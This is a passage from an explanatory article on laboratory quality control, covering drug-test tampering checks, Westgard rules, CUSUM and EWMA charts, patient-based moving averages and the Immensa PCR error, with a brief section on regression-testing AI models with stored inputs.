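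The researchers adulterated the samples themselves, at room temperature and without varying the concentrations. Their results show how well the network recognises the kinds of tampering they chose, but not how well it would perform against a donor who tries something else. A stronger test would let a separate team study the detector, try to defeat it under controlled conditions, and measure how much of the original detection rate remains.

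### Watching the donor

Direct observation works even against a perfect imitation of urine, because the observer sees where the sample comes from. But observation is intrusive, so federal rules require it only in certain circumstances, such as after an abnormal temperature reading or an unexplained invalid result, or when a worker is tested before returning to duty. In a routine test, a substitute that passes every other check never triggers an observed collection. The most reliable check is therefore triggered mainly for donors who have adapted least to the other checks.

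Testing oral fluid avoids this problem because staff can observe every collection without watching anyone urinate. HHS currently requires no validity tests for oral fluid. DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2022) gave cheating on urine tests as one reason to allow oral fluid testing. However, oral fluid tests detect drug use over a shorter period than urine tests, and people have begun trying to defeat them too.

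DOT authorised oral fluid testing in 2023, but employers can't use it until HHS has certified two laboratories, one for the main sample and another to check disputed results. None was certified when DOT published a further rule in May, which keeps observed urine collection as the fallback (Federal Register, 2026). In October the Food and Drug Administration removed a separate obstacle by exempting certain drug tests from premarket notification (Garner-Bunch, *FDA action clears major hurdle for DOT oral fluid drug testing*, 2026). Trucking companies were still waiting in November, according to Lockridge's *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting* (2026).

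## Control samples and the Westgard rules

The checks described so far test for a fault in a single sample. To detect a lasting shift, such as drift in an instrument, laboratories measure control samples. If a control's measured value changes by more than chance would explain, the laboratory holds patients' results until staff find the cause. American laboratories must measure at least two controls in each run, which is the batch of patient samples those controls are used to check.

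### From control values to a decision

Staff plot the control values on a Levey-Jennings chart, a medical version of the control charts that factories use. The chart shows the measured value against time, with horizontal lines at the control's average and at one, two and three standard deviations (SD) above and below it. The laboratory calculates the average and SD from its own measurements, taken while the instrument is working properly.

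A control rule defines which values count as an alarm. In the usual notation, 1-2s means one value more than 2 SD from the average, and 2-2s means two in a row more than 2 SD from the average on the same side of it. In *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, James Westgard explains why laboratories combine such rules by telling a story about his daughter's late nights, which he admits isn't entirely true. She would get into trouble for staying out past three o'clock once, past two o'clock twice, or past one o'clock four times.

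Westgard, Groth and colleagues (1977), in *Combined Shewhart-Cusum Control Chart for Improved Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry*, give these 14 values for a control with an average of 100 and an SD of 5:

104, 98, 102, 108, 109, 106, 96, 104, 98, 89, 92, 92, 94, 93

The table applies the main Westgard rules to them.

| Rule | What triggers an alarm | Result for this series |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One value above 110 or below 90 | Alarm at the tenth value (89) |
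| 1-3s | One value above 115 or below 85 | No alarm |
| 2-2s | Two in a row above 110, or two in a row below 90 | No alarm |
| R-4s | One value above 110 and another below 90 in the same run | No alarm |
| 4-1s | Four in a row above 105, or four in a row below 95 | Alarm at the thirteenth value (94) |
| 10x | Ten in a row on the same side of 100 | No alarm, but the last six are below 100 |

The value of 89 could easily be due to chance. Four values in a row below 95 are stronger evidence of a fault, because a sound instrument would produce them only about once in 1,600 sets of four. The 2-2s, 4-1s and 10x rules all test for a shift in one direction, while R-4s tests for greater scatter, which pushes some values too high and others too low.

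The original 1981 scheme used the 1-2s rule only as a warning to check the other rules. Many laboratories reject runs based on it anyway, which causes a lot of false alarms.

### The power function

Laboratories describe a rule by two probabilities. The probability of false rejection is the chance that the rule rejects a run when the instrument has only its ordinary variation. The probability of error detection is the chance that it rejects a run when there is also an error of a given size. These are the false alarm rate and the detection rate, applied to runs instead of single inputs. A rule's power function gives the chance of rejection for each size of added error. It equals the false alarm rate when the added error is zero and rises towards 100% as the error grows.

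Suppose a laboratory measures N controls in each run and rejects the run if any of them is more than c SD from its average. If a fault shifts every measurement by Δ SD, then

P(reject) = 1 − [Φ(c − Δ) − Φ(−c − Δ)]^N

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one control stays within the limits, and the run passes only if all N of them do.

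With two controls and 2 SD limits, each control has a 95.4% chance of passing when the instrument is working correctly. Both pass 91.1% of the time, so the laboratory rejects about 9% of good runs. After an upward shift of 2 SD, the new average lies on the upper limit. Each control then has a 50% chance of passing, both pass 25% of the time, and the laboratory detects the shift in 75% of runs. Widening the limits to 3 SD reduces the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but it also reduces the detection rate to 29%.

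Adding rules to the 3 SD limits recovers some of the lost detection. If the laboratory also applies 2-2s to the two controls in a run, the detection rate rises from 29% to 41%, while the false alarm rate rises only from 0.54% to 0.63%. Adding R-4s increases the false alarm rate to 0.72% but doesn't improve the detection of shifts, because a shift moves both controls in the same direction. R-4s helps slightly with scatter, raising the detection rate from about 27% to 28% if the SD doubles.

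Each additional rule improves detection less. In *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020) simulated a single control and a 2 SD shift. The 1-3s rule detected 16% of shifts, adding 2-2s raised this to 24%, and adding 4-1s raised it to 29%. The 10x and R-4s rules added almost nothing, and the full set had a false alarm rate of 0.63%, more than twice the rate for 1-3s alone.

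Walker and colleagues also argue that the usual definition of a false alarm is too narrow, because it covers only instruments with no shift. If a shift of 1 SD is too small to matter, an alarm about it also wastes time, and the full set of rules raises such an alarm 7.7% of the time.

False alarms can also change how staff respond. Sten Westgard (2025) complains in *What we get rong about Westgard Rules* that many laboratories react to a 1-2s alarm by remeasuring the control until it passes. One repeat is easier to defend than he suggests. If a laboratory with two controls rejects a run only when a second pair of measurements also fails, it detects 56% of 2 SD shifts with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Combining the 1-3s and 2-2s rules detects 41%, with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. But every further repeat gives a faulty instrument another chance to pass, and with three repeats the detection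 rate falls to 32%.

He also warns against using the wide ranges that manufacturers print for their controls. If the SD on the chart is twice the laboratory's real SD, a 1-3s rule acts as a 1-6s rule, and two controls will almost never detect a 2 SD shift.

### How large a shift matters

To choose a rule, a laboratory first needs to know how large a shift would harm patients. Westgard, Bayat and Westgard (2018), in *Analytical Sigma metrics*, start from the allowable error, the largest difference from the true value that a result may have. They subtract the method's bias (its average error) and divide by its coefficient of variation (CV):

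sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) / CV

A cholesterol test with an allowable error of 10% (the American limit), a bias of 2% and a CV of 2% has a sigma of (10 − 2) / 2 = 4. If a patient's true value is 100, results average 102 with an SD of about 2. The limit of 110 is therefore 4 SD above the average, and about 3 results in 100,000 exceed it.

Now suppose the instrument drifts upward. The critical shift is the one that leaves 5% of results beyond the allowable error. Since 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.65 SD above its average, the shifted average must be 1.65 SD below the limit:

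critical shift = sigma − 1.65 = 4 − 1.65 = 2.35 SD

The average is then 106.7, and 1 result in 20 exceeds 110.

The size of the shift that a control rule must detect depends heavily on the allowable error, which varies by country. For cholesterol, Westgard, Bayat and Westgard list 13% in Germany and 6% in Australia for values above 5 mmol/L. For the same instrument, the German figure gives a critical shift of 3.85 SD, which two controls with 3 SD limits detect 96% of the time. The Australian figure gives a critical shift of 0.35 SD, which no practical rule can detect reliably within one run.

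Sigma also guides how often to measure controls. According to Westgard, Bayat and Westgard, a six-sigma method may need one control for every 1,000 or more patient samples, while a three-sigma method needs one for every 50 to 100.

### Choosing the limit from the harm

James Westgard's *QC - The Chances of Rejection* gives a common target of detecting 90% of medically important errors while rejecting no more than 5% of sound runs. The table shows how several rules perform with two measurements of one control. The positive predictive value (PPV) is based on the assumption that 1 run in 100 has a critical shift of 2.35 SD and the rest have no shift.

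| Rule | False alarm rate | Detects 2 SD | Detects 2.35 SD | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | 0.5% | 29% | 45% | 46% |
| 1-3s with 2-2s | 0.6% | 41% | 59% | 49% |
| 1-2s | 8.9% | 75% | 87% | 9% |
| Average of both beyond 1.47 SD | 3.8% | 77% | 89% | 19% |

The last rule comes from *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (Åsberg and Bolann, 2024). The rule detects more shifts than 1-2s, with less than half as many false alarms. Averaging the two measurements works because their chance errors partly cancel out, while a shift affects both equally.

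Åsberg and Bolann derive the limit of 1.47 SD from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the chance of a critical shift in a run, B the benefit to patients of detecting it, and C the cost to them of a false alarm, such as a delayed result. An alarm is worthwhile if the control values are at least this many times as likely with the shift as without it:

minimum likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / p] / (B / C)

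The figures in this example are invented. With p at 1% and B at 50 times C, the ratio is 99 / 50 = 1.98, which sets the limit for the average of two controls at 1.47 SD. If B is only 10 times C, the limit widens to 1.81 SD, and the rule detects 78% of critical shifts with a false alarm rate of 1%. If B is 500 times C, the limit narrows to 0.98 SD, and the rule detects 97% with a false alarm rate of 17%.

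Nobody knows B and C precisely, but any fixed limit involves an assumption about them. Åsberg and Bolann point out that laboratories have traditionally preferred false alarm rates below 1%. Such low rates are best only if critical shifts are very rare or do little more harm than a false alarm.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

The 1-3s rule ignores all earlier runs, so it is slow to detect a small shift. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations over time. In the version that Westgard, Groth and colleagues describe, the laboratory sets a reference value k halfway between the normal average and the shifted average that it wants to detect. When a control value x passes k, the laboratory begins a running sum:

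CUSUM = Σ (x − k)

The CUSUM stops if the sum changes sign and raises an alarm if the sum passes a limit h. In the series above, k is 95 on the low side and h is −13.5. From the tenth value on, the sum is −6, −9, −12, −13 and −15, so the alarm comes at the fourteenth value. Simulations by Westgard, Groth and colleagues suggest that adding a CUSUM to limits of about 3 SD roughly doubles the chance of detecting a 1 SD shift, with a small increase in false alarms.

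An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent values more weight than old ones. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, define it as

Z_i = λx_i + (1 − λ)Z_{i−1}

where x_i is the latest value and λ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The chart raises an alarm when Z is outside

μ ± Lσ√(λ / (2 − λ))

where μ and σ are the control's normal average and SD, and L sets the width of the limits. With λ at 0.25 and L at 3, the lower limit for the same series is 94.3. Z has fallen to 94.7 by the fourteenth value, and another 93 would trigger the alarm. On this series, 4-1s is faster than both charts, but one series can't show which method is best.

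A fairer comparison uses the average run length, which is the average number of control values before an alarm. It should be long for a sound instrument and short after a shift. For a rule that judges each value separately, it equals 1 / P(alarm). Limits of 3.09 SD give a false alarm once in 500 values on average. Lucas and Saccucci found that a chart with these limits takes an average of 54.6 values to detect a 1 SD shift, while an EWMA chart with the same false alarm rate takes 10.9. For large shifts, the simple chart is slightly faster, taking 1.2 values at 4 SD while the EWMA chart takes 1.7. The CUSUM performs about as well as the EWMA.

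An EWMA also detects small shifts more often than the combined Westgard rules. *The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) rule* (Linnet, 2006) simulated runs with four controls and set the false alarm rate of both methods to 1.7%. The EWMA detected a 1 SD shift with a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the combined Westgard rules. Because the false alarm rates were matched, this is good evidence that the EWMA uses the same control values more efficiently.

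Even so, Walker and colleagues write that clinical laboratories rarely use either chart. In 1977 the extra arithmetic was a good reason to avoid them, but computers now do that arithmetic. Åsberg and Bolann suspect that rules based on averages remain rare because laboratories haven't asked software vendors for them.

### Disputes over the rules

*Comparison of quality-control rules used in clinical chemistry laboratories* (1993) showed that a fundamental formula in another of Westgard's 1977 papers was wrong, though the results he derived from it were not seriously wrong. It also found, more importantly for practice, that a well-chosen CUSUM is close to optimal for all the kinds of error it considered, so a laboratory wouldn't need to choose among many combinations of rules.

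A more recent dispute concerns software that recommends rules for each test. Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*, tried its suggested rules for two months in Bolzano on five blood proteins. The average CV was 4.2% before and after, and average sigma rose only from 3.75 to 3.77. They concluded that the new rules had not improved monitoring.

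Westgard and Bayat (2025), in *Reply to Christelli et al*, answer that expecting a control rule to improve CV or sigma is like expecting a smoke detector to make a house less flammable. CV and sigma describe how well the instrument works when nothing is wrong, while a rule should improve the detection of faults. They calculate that for one protein, alpha-1 antitrypsin, the first set of new rules raised the detection rate from 15% to 69% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. Their company sold the software's algorithms to its owner more than 15 years ago, and they say they receive no revenue from the software.

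Their objection is correct, so the Bolzano study can't show that the rules failed. But the 69% is a calculation that nobody tested on real faults. The new set included 10x, which needs five days of data in a laboratory that measures two controls once a day. Some of the extra detections would come after patients had received several days of faulty results. Staff in Bolzano also found rules of this type hard to follow, because values often stayed on one side of the average. Some of those alarms may have come from shifts too small to matter.

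Others want to replace fixed rules with AI. Sten Westgard (2026), in *AI Slop in QC is getting out-of-control*, found serious errors in AI-generated teaching charts on LinkedIn and doubts that AI can interpret a real chart if it can't draw one. He also quotes an unnamed commenter who argues that Westgard rules detect a fault but don't identify its cause, while AI can analyse many variables together and predict failures. Neither argument is strong, because bad illustrations are poor evidence about programs that monitor numbers, and the commenter gives no detection or false alarm rates.

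AI can improve little on a CUSUM for detecting a simple shift in one control, because the CUSUM is already close to optimal. It could help more with faults that affect several tests at once or develop in unusual ways. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process*, a review of a blood-clotting test, finds that machine learning's reported gains in detecting drift vary widely between datasets, and that few studies have tested it prospectively in several laboratories. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends using machine learning programs to supplement control samples. This is sensible, because a program that analyses only patients' results has no known value to compare them with.

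### Faults that controls can't reveal

A control sample goes straight into the instrument, so it can't reveal swapped or contaminated tubes, a long delay before analysis, or a substance in one patient's blood that interferes with the test.

Controls can also mislead when a laboratory starts using a new batch of reagent. Manufacturers add preservatives to control material, and often freeze-dry it, so that it lasts for months, but it may then react differently with the new reagent than fresh blood does. Suppose the new batch raises the control by 4% but leaves patients' results unchanged. The chart raises an alarm, and if staff recalibrate the instrument to bring the control back to its old value, every patient's result will be about 4% too low. It is worse if patients' results change while the control stays the same, because no alarm sounds. Laboratories can avoid both problems by measuring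 the same patient samples with the old and new batches and comparing the results.

### Fixed test inputs for an AI model

Developers can check an AI model in a similar way. They store a fixed set of inputs with known answers, run them through the deployed system at intervals and after every update, and compare the outputs with earlier ones. This can reveal that someone has installed the wrong version of the model, or that a software update has changed how the system resizes images.

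A fully deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference is a real change, and developers only have to decide whether it matters. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary as control values do. Suppose a model answers 400 stored questions every night and gets an average of 360 right, with an SD of 4. A score of 346 is 3.5 SD below the average and would trigger a 1-3s alarm. If an update lowers the average to 356, a shift of 1 SD, a chart with 3.09 SD limits would take about 55 nights to detect it and an EWMA about 11. Developers could also run the questions nine times in one night and average the scores. This would cut the SD to a third, so the same drop would be a shift of 3 SD.

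The total score can hide the changes that matter most. Four extra wrong answers about drug doses may do more harm than four about film trivia, but they change the total by the same amount. Developers can therefore set separate limits for different kinds of question, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Where test inputs enter the system also matters. If software sends Celsius readings to a system expecting Fahrenheit, a stored reading would expose the error only if it entered before the faulty step. Stored photographs can't reveal a dirty camera lens, just as a control sample can't reveal a badly drawn tube of blood.

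Like control material, test inputs may respond to a change differently from real ones. If the stored test questions end up in a model's training data, its score can rise without any improvement on users' questions. The stored inputs also stay the same when users' inputs change. After a hospital buys a new scanner, a model that reads X-rays may make many more mistakes, yet still give the right answer for every stored image from the old scanner.

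## Moving averages of patient results

Control samples test an instrument only when staff measure them, and they may react differently from patients' blood. Patient-based quality control avoids both problems by tracking a running statistic of patients' results. Individual patients vary, but the average of many should stay about the same from day to day, so a sudden rise may mean the instrument has drifted. Hoffmann and Waid's 1965 version averaged only results roughly within the healthy range. Paxton (2020) writes that haematology laboratories have widely used such methods for 40 years, while control samples still dominate elsewhere.

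### From patients' results to an alarm

*Moving average quality control* (van Rossum, 2019) describes three parts of a moving average: a rule for which results to include, a formula for the average, and control limits. When a sodium result arrives, the software first excludes it if it comes from a control sample, and may also exclude results from certain wards. It then deals with extreme values, because a few very sick patients could otherwise move the average. Truncation discards any result outside set limits, while winsorization replaces it with the nearest limit, so a sodium of 152 counts as 150 if the upper limit is 150.

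The software then adds the result to a block of recent ones, drops the oldest and recalculates the average. Laboratories can use a mean, a median (often better for skewed results) or an EWMA like those for control samples. If the new average is outside the control limits, the software raises an alarm. Some versions raise an alarm only after several averages in a row are outside the limits.

Truncation can hide a large fault. In van Rossum's simulations, a sodium average that included only results from 120 to 160 mmol/L quickly detected a 10% error but could not detect a 20% one. A 10% error turns a sodium of 140 into 154, which is still included, but a 20% error turns it into 168, so the software discards nearly every faulty result and the average hardly changes. Winsorization would avoid this by counting each 168 as 160. A laboratory that prefers truncation should also track how many results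 it discards.

### Block size and delay

Suppose sodium results average 140 mmol/L with a standard deviation (σ) of 3.5, as on one of the instruments that Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2021) simulated in *Impact of combining data from multiple instruments*. If the results are independent, the average of a block of N results has a standard error of σ / √N. For a block of 50, this is

3.5 / √50 = 0.49

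With limits three standard errors either side of 140, the software raises an alarm below 138.5 or above 141.5. Now suppose a fault adds δ to every result. After n faulty results, the average has moved by about nδ / N, and it reaches the limit when

n = 3σ√N / δ

This holds as long as n is no larger than N. The table gives the number of faulty results for three block sizes. A dash means that even if every result in the block were faulty, its expected average would be inside the limits, so an alarm would depend on chance.

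| Block size | Control limits | Fault of 1 mmol/L | 2 mmol/L | 4 mmol/L | 10 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 136.7 to 143.3 | – | – | 9 | 4 |
| 50 | 138.5 to 141.5 | – | 38 | 19 | 8 |
| 200 | 139.3 to 140.7 | 149 | 75 | 38 | 15 |

A larger block can detect smaller shifts but takes longer to detect large ones. Making the block four times as large halves the smallest shift the average can reliably detect and doubles the delay for every shift the smaller block could already detect.

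Sodium suits this method because people's levels differ so little, which is also why it is poor at revealing swapped tubes. Hong and colleagues report analytical variation that gives repeated measurements of one sample a standard deviation of about 1.5 mmol/L. The average of six patients' results is about as precise as one control measurement. If patients' results varied ten times as much as repeated measurements of one sample, matching that precision would take 100 patients.

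James Westgard objects in *Trying your patience while trying out Patient-Based QC* (2020) that the method isn't "real time", because a laboratory must analyse a block of patient samples before it knows whether anything is wrong. That is true of versions that wait for each new block to fill, as the usual haematology method does. A moving block includes earlier results, so it can raise an alarm when just 8 of its 50 results are faulty. Westgard is right that laboratories still need control samples when starting up an instrument and when investigating an alarm.

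### How many patients a fault affects

The usual measure of delay is the average number of patients affected before error detection (ANPed). It counts the results the laboratory produces between the start of a fault and the first alarm. In *Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*, Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues explain how to estimate it from past data.

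The laboratory takes results, in their original order, from a period when the instrument was working properly. It first runs the algorithm on the unaltered results to count false alarms. In Loh and colleagues' sodium example, with a block of 20, 7 of 1,000 averages were outside the limits, a false alarm rate of 0.7%. They then added 3 mmol/L, the allowable error, to 200 consecutive results. The alarm came after 10 results in one trial and after 11 in another that started later. When they subtracted 3 mmol/L instead, the alarm came after 7. The laboratory repeats this from many starting points and averages the counts to get the ANPed.

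To tune the method, the laboratory tries many combinations of block size, truncation and formula, and sets the limits for each so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen value. The false alarm rate has to be the same for every combination because narrower limits always detect a fault sooner. The laboratory keeps the combination with the shortest delay and checks it on separate data. Van Rossum describes a strict version that sets the limits at the highest and lowest averages in the training data, so that there are no false alarms in that data. The simulation must add the error before truncation, or it will not show the problem with 20% errors.

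Laboratories can report the median delay instead of the average, since a few very long delays distort an average. Both figures depend on which result the count stops at. Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, report median delays of 0 to 7 results for an EWMA on thyroid and clotting tests. Their alarm needed five consecutive values beyond the limits, but they counted only to the first of the five, so staff would receive the alarm four results later than the reported delay.

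Loh and colleagues suggest an ANPed smaller than the number of patient samples between control measurements. They also describe protecting the patients in between by holding each result until the rest of its block has passed. This works best in a busy laboratory, because one that measures only 39 sodium samples a day with a block of 25 would hold some results for more than half a day.

### When the patients change

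The average depends on the patients as well as on the instrument:

average result = Σ (share of each group × true average of that group) + instrument error

Suppose inpatients' sodium averages 138 mmol/L and outpatients' 141, and each group supplies half the samples, so the overall average is 139.5. On Saturday the clinics close, inpatients supply 90% of samples, and the average drops to 138.3. The software can't distinguish this from an instrument that reads 1.2 mmol/L too low. A larger block makes the problem worse, because it narrows the limits without reducing the drop. A drop of 1.2 is within the limits for a block of 50 but well outside those for a block of 200.

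Such differences can be nearly as large as the errors a laboratory wants to detect. In Yilmaz and colleagues' hospital, the median creatinine was 75 micromoles per litre for inpatients and 66 for outpatients, a gap of 14%, and the error they were trying to detect was 15%. Van Rossum adds that intensive care and children's wards send samples in batches after each round, which gives every laboratory its own daily and weekly pattern. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also list the season, referral patterns and changes in which tests doctors order as sources of variation.

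The simplest correction is to set limits wide enough for the normal pattern. Loh and colleagues recommend at least six months of data to cover enough weekends, and preferably a year to cover the seasons. They would leave out data from before a major change in practice, such as a new treatment protocol at a cancer hospital. But wide limits miss small faults. A laboratory can instead exclude results from an unusual ward, as Yilmaz and colleagues did with the dialysis clinic, but then it has fewer results to average and detects faults later.

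A more precise correction uses regression to predict each result from what the laboratory knows about the patient, then averages the differences between actual and predicted results. In the example above, the predictions are 138 for inpatients and 141 for outpatients. The average difference stays at zero on Saturday, but an instrument error of 1.2 would still shift it by 1.2. Regression can correct only for patient differences that the laboratory has recorded, so the average will still shift if a hospital starts admitting sicker patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis.

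Lorde and colleagues describe an early version by Sampson and colleagues, who predicted each of 14 blood tests from the other 13, the time of day and the day of the week. This method detected 98% of the errors they added to albumin results, after 7 to 80 samples. A simpler version that used only the test results detected 61%, after 87 to 172 samples. Sampson and colleagues set the specificity at 90%, so false alarms would be much more common than most laboratories accept.

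### Regression and machine learning

Duan and colleagues compared ordinary moving statistics with versions that adjusted for sex, department, diagnosis and whether the patient was in hospital. The table gives the best average delay that Lorde and colleagues reported for each type, measured in number of patients. The averages leave out extreme values.

| Test | Error added | Ordinary | Regression-adjusted | Reduction |
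|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 2% | 83.4 | 56.5 | 32% |
| Chloride | 5% | 11.0 | 7.5 | 32% |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 16% | 126.0 | 51.5 | 59% |
| Creatinine | 12% | 199.8 | 56.2 | 72% |

The gains were largest for creatinine and ALT, which makes sense because their levels vary more between people and some of that variation is predictable. Creatinine, for example, tends to be higher in men.

Some studies of machine learning programs report larger gains. Lorde and colleagues describe a random forest by Zhou and colleagues that detected small errors in five tests after 8 to 22 samples, compared with 50 to more than 1,000 for ordinary methods. Liang and colleagues trained a decision tree model on data from eight hospitals and tested it on data from three others. It was faster than an ordinary EWMA for nine of ten tests. For red cell count it was slower, with a median delay of 2,460 samples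 compared with 2,298 for the EWMA, and both delays are too long for either method to be much use.

*A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. In one method, a neural network predicted tumour marker results from age, sex, department, diagnosis and a baseline value, and an EWMA monitored the differences between predicted and actual results. Across six markers, this reduced the average number of patients affected by 62% compared with an EWMA of the raw results. Another learned method, which first sorted patients into similar groups, increased that number by 23%.

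The 62% is an average over very different cases. Su and colleagues ran only ten simulations for each kind of error, and only half of the differences were statistically significant. For the marker CA19-9, neither the neural network nor the ordinary method detected a fixed upward error of 25% of the median. For another marker, both methods had a false alarm rate of 0.5% until the team widened the limits by a quarter.

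The errors in all these studies were also simulated, and they usually began suddenly and affected every result in the same way. A real fault may develop slowly or affect only some samples. Su and colleagues report one real case, in which a delay before centrifuging had raised a batch of results. The neural network detected the error a day before the ordinary method did.

Dong, Meng and colleagues, in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, tested a commercial program on nine real events, such as changes of reagent and calibration. They say it raised a cholesterol alarm on 19 September, three days before control samples showed a clear error. But they also date the start of the fault to 22 September, and they define an alarm before a fault begins as a false alarm, so the case is weak evidence for early detection.

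### Alarms in daily use

In *Ten-Month Evaluation of the Routine Application of Patient Moving Average*, van Rossum and a colleague describe how the Netherlands Cancer Institute used moving averages for 16 routine tests and investigated the alarms. Technicians first ran a control sample, because its result can't be affected by a change in patients. They then repeated four patient samples, choosing high results if the average was too high and low ones if it was too low. Finally, they looked for other causes, such as one patient with extreme values.

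The moving averages triggered 202 alarms in ten months, or 4.67 a week. This was 0.030% of all averages, and sodium caused the most alarms. Of the alarms with a complete investigation on record, 26.0% revealed an error larger than the allowable bias, 13.7% one larger than the total allowable error, and 9.2% led to an immediate correction. The positive predictive value (PPV) therefore depends on which errors count as faults, but even 9.2% is higher than the 5.2% of delta check episodes in which the Q-Probes laboratories found any testing problem.

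The detection rate is unknown, because nobody could count the faults that raised no alarm. Westgard also points out that the hospital chose tests for which it expected moving averages to help. On the other hand, van Rossum, who sells the software that set the limits, says that a small hospital with many very sick patients is an unfavourable place for the method.

In *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control*, Lukić and Ignjatović (2021) give the cause of every alarm in a small outpatient laboratory in Belgrade. Over six months, 17 of 73,059 averages (0.023%) triggered an alarm. Lukić and Ignjatović classify 11 of the alarms as pre-analytical, but most of these came from correct results, such as low albumin in two pregnant women or very high cholesterol in patients with a history of it. Only four alarms revealed a fault. One sample was diluted,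 one contained too much fat, and the sodium measurement had drifted twice.

In both sodium alarms, the moving average detected real drift that the control rules had missed, before the drift was large enough to matter. Control samples had moved by only 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, too little to break a control rule. When staff recalibrated the instrument and measured that day's samples again, no patient's sodium changed by more than the allowable 4 mmol/L.

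### A small error near a cut-off

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) should be almost undetectable after surgery to remove the prostate, and a detectable level suggests a poorer outlook. *Moving sum of number of positive patient result as a quality control tool* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory whose PSA test began to read 0.03 µg/L too high. The laboratory treated anything below 0.03 µg/L as undetectable, so it began to report detectable PSA in men whose levels had previously been undetectable.

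Control samples missed the error because the lowest one available contained 0.86 µg/L of PSA. The error added only 0.03 µg/L, or 3.5% of that, and each of the four control rules that Liu and colleagues simulated had less than a 10% chance of detecting it. A moving average was slow to detect it because PSA varies so much between patients that the limits have to be wide.

A running count of detectable results was much faster than a moving average at detecting a small error, because many results are just below the cut-off and a tiny increase makes them detectable. Suppose PSA results have a standard deviation of 5 µg/L. The average of 100 results then has a standard error of 0.5 µg/L, so an error of 0.03 µg/L is too small to notice. If the same error raises the share of detectable results from 60% to 75%, that share has risen by about three standard errors, since its standard error is about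 5 percentage points.

Li, Cao and colleagues, in *Moving Rate of Positive Patient Results as a Quality Control Tool*, found the same for troponin, a marker of heart damage. In all nine of their simulations, a running share of results above 5 ng/L detected an upward error of 5 ng/L within a normal day's 180 results. The moving average did so only for errors of 20 ng/L or more. When the cut-off was 52 ng/L, the running share did so only for errors of at least 40 ng/L. A laboratory therefore has to set the cut-off near the values where a small error would change treatment.

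### The Immensa laboratory

In 2021 a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, run by Immensa Health Clinic, told thousands of people with COVID-19 that they didn't have it, because staff had set the threshold between positive and negative results incorrectly (Royal College of Pathologists, 2022). According to Health Business's *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting of PCR test results*, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) estimated that about 39,000 results between 2 September and 12 October were wrongly negative, around 10% of the samples the laboratory tested in that time. UKHSA published its findings in *Serious Untoward Incident investigation into misreporting of PCR test results*.

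The problem came to light outside the laboratory. The Week's *Why some PCR results were negative after a positive lateral flow test* reports that UKHSA began to investigate after a rapid rise in the number of schoolchildren who tested positive at home and then negative at a laboratory. The biologist Kit Yates told The Week that someone should have noticed sooner that only about 1% to 1.25% of the laboratory's tests were positive, compared with a national average of 12%. UKHSA's estimate supports him, since adding the missing 10% brings the laboratory's rate to about 11%.

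A running positivity rate would almost certainly have shown this quickly. At 12% positivity, a running block of 500 tests would contain 60 positives on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a limit three standard deviations below the average is 38. If the rate suddenly fell to 1.1%, the count would reach that limit after about 200 more tests. UKHSA's figures imply that the laboratory tested about 9,500 samples a day, so this would take about half an hour. Even if the limit were lowered to 25 to allow for changes in who was being tested, the count would reach it in less than an hour.

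That calculation assumes the laboratory had a sound baseline. If its threshold was wrong from the first sample, there was no fall to detect, and only a comparison with other laboratories would have revealed the fault. Infection rates differ between regions, so the comparison needs wide limits, but a tenfold gap would exceed any reasonable limit. Someone also has to be responsible for watching the rate and able to hold the results. According to Health Business, UKHSA concluded that no single action by NHS Test and Trace, which ran the national testing programme, could have prevented the errors, but UKHSA also found ways to detect similar errors earlier.

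### Counting failed delta checks

Another way to reduce the effect of patient mix is to compare each patient's result with their own earlier results. A delta check that fails for one patient probably reflects a real change, but if creatinine rises sharply in many patients in a row, the instrument is a more likely cause. Yilmaz and colleagues used this idea to build a monitor that they call the moving percentage of failed delta checks.

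Each patient with a creatinine result from the past year scores +1 if the new result is more than 19% higher, −1 if it is more than 19% lower, and 0 otherwise. The software averages the last 20 scores and raises an alarm if the average is above +35% or below −30% three times in a row. Real changes in different patients tend to cancel out, while a fault shifts everyone's results in the same direction. If stable patients vary as much as Yilmaz and colleagues assume, an instrument that reads 15% too high would give about 30% of them a score of +1.

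When a 15% error was added to a week of real results, the median delay before detection was 34 patients for an upward error and 29 for a downward one, or 18 minutes in the busy laboratory studied. The method detected 106 of 110 simulated errors (96%) and raised false alarms in 8 of the 55 unaltered batches (about 14%).

Those eight false alarms came from one test in one week, whereas Van Rossum's laboratory had fewer than five alarms of any kind a week from 16 tests. Yilmaz and colleagues attribute their false alarms to changes in the patient population, so comparing patients with their own earlier results reduced that problem but didn't remove it. For instance, patients who have just received fluids may all show a fall in creatinine. The team also used the same week of data to choose the limits and measure performance, so the results would probably be worse in later weeks.

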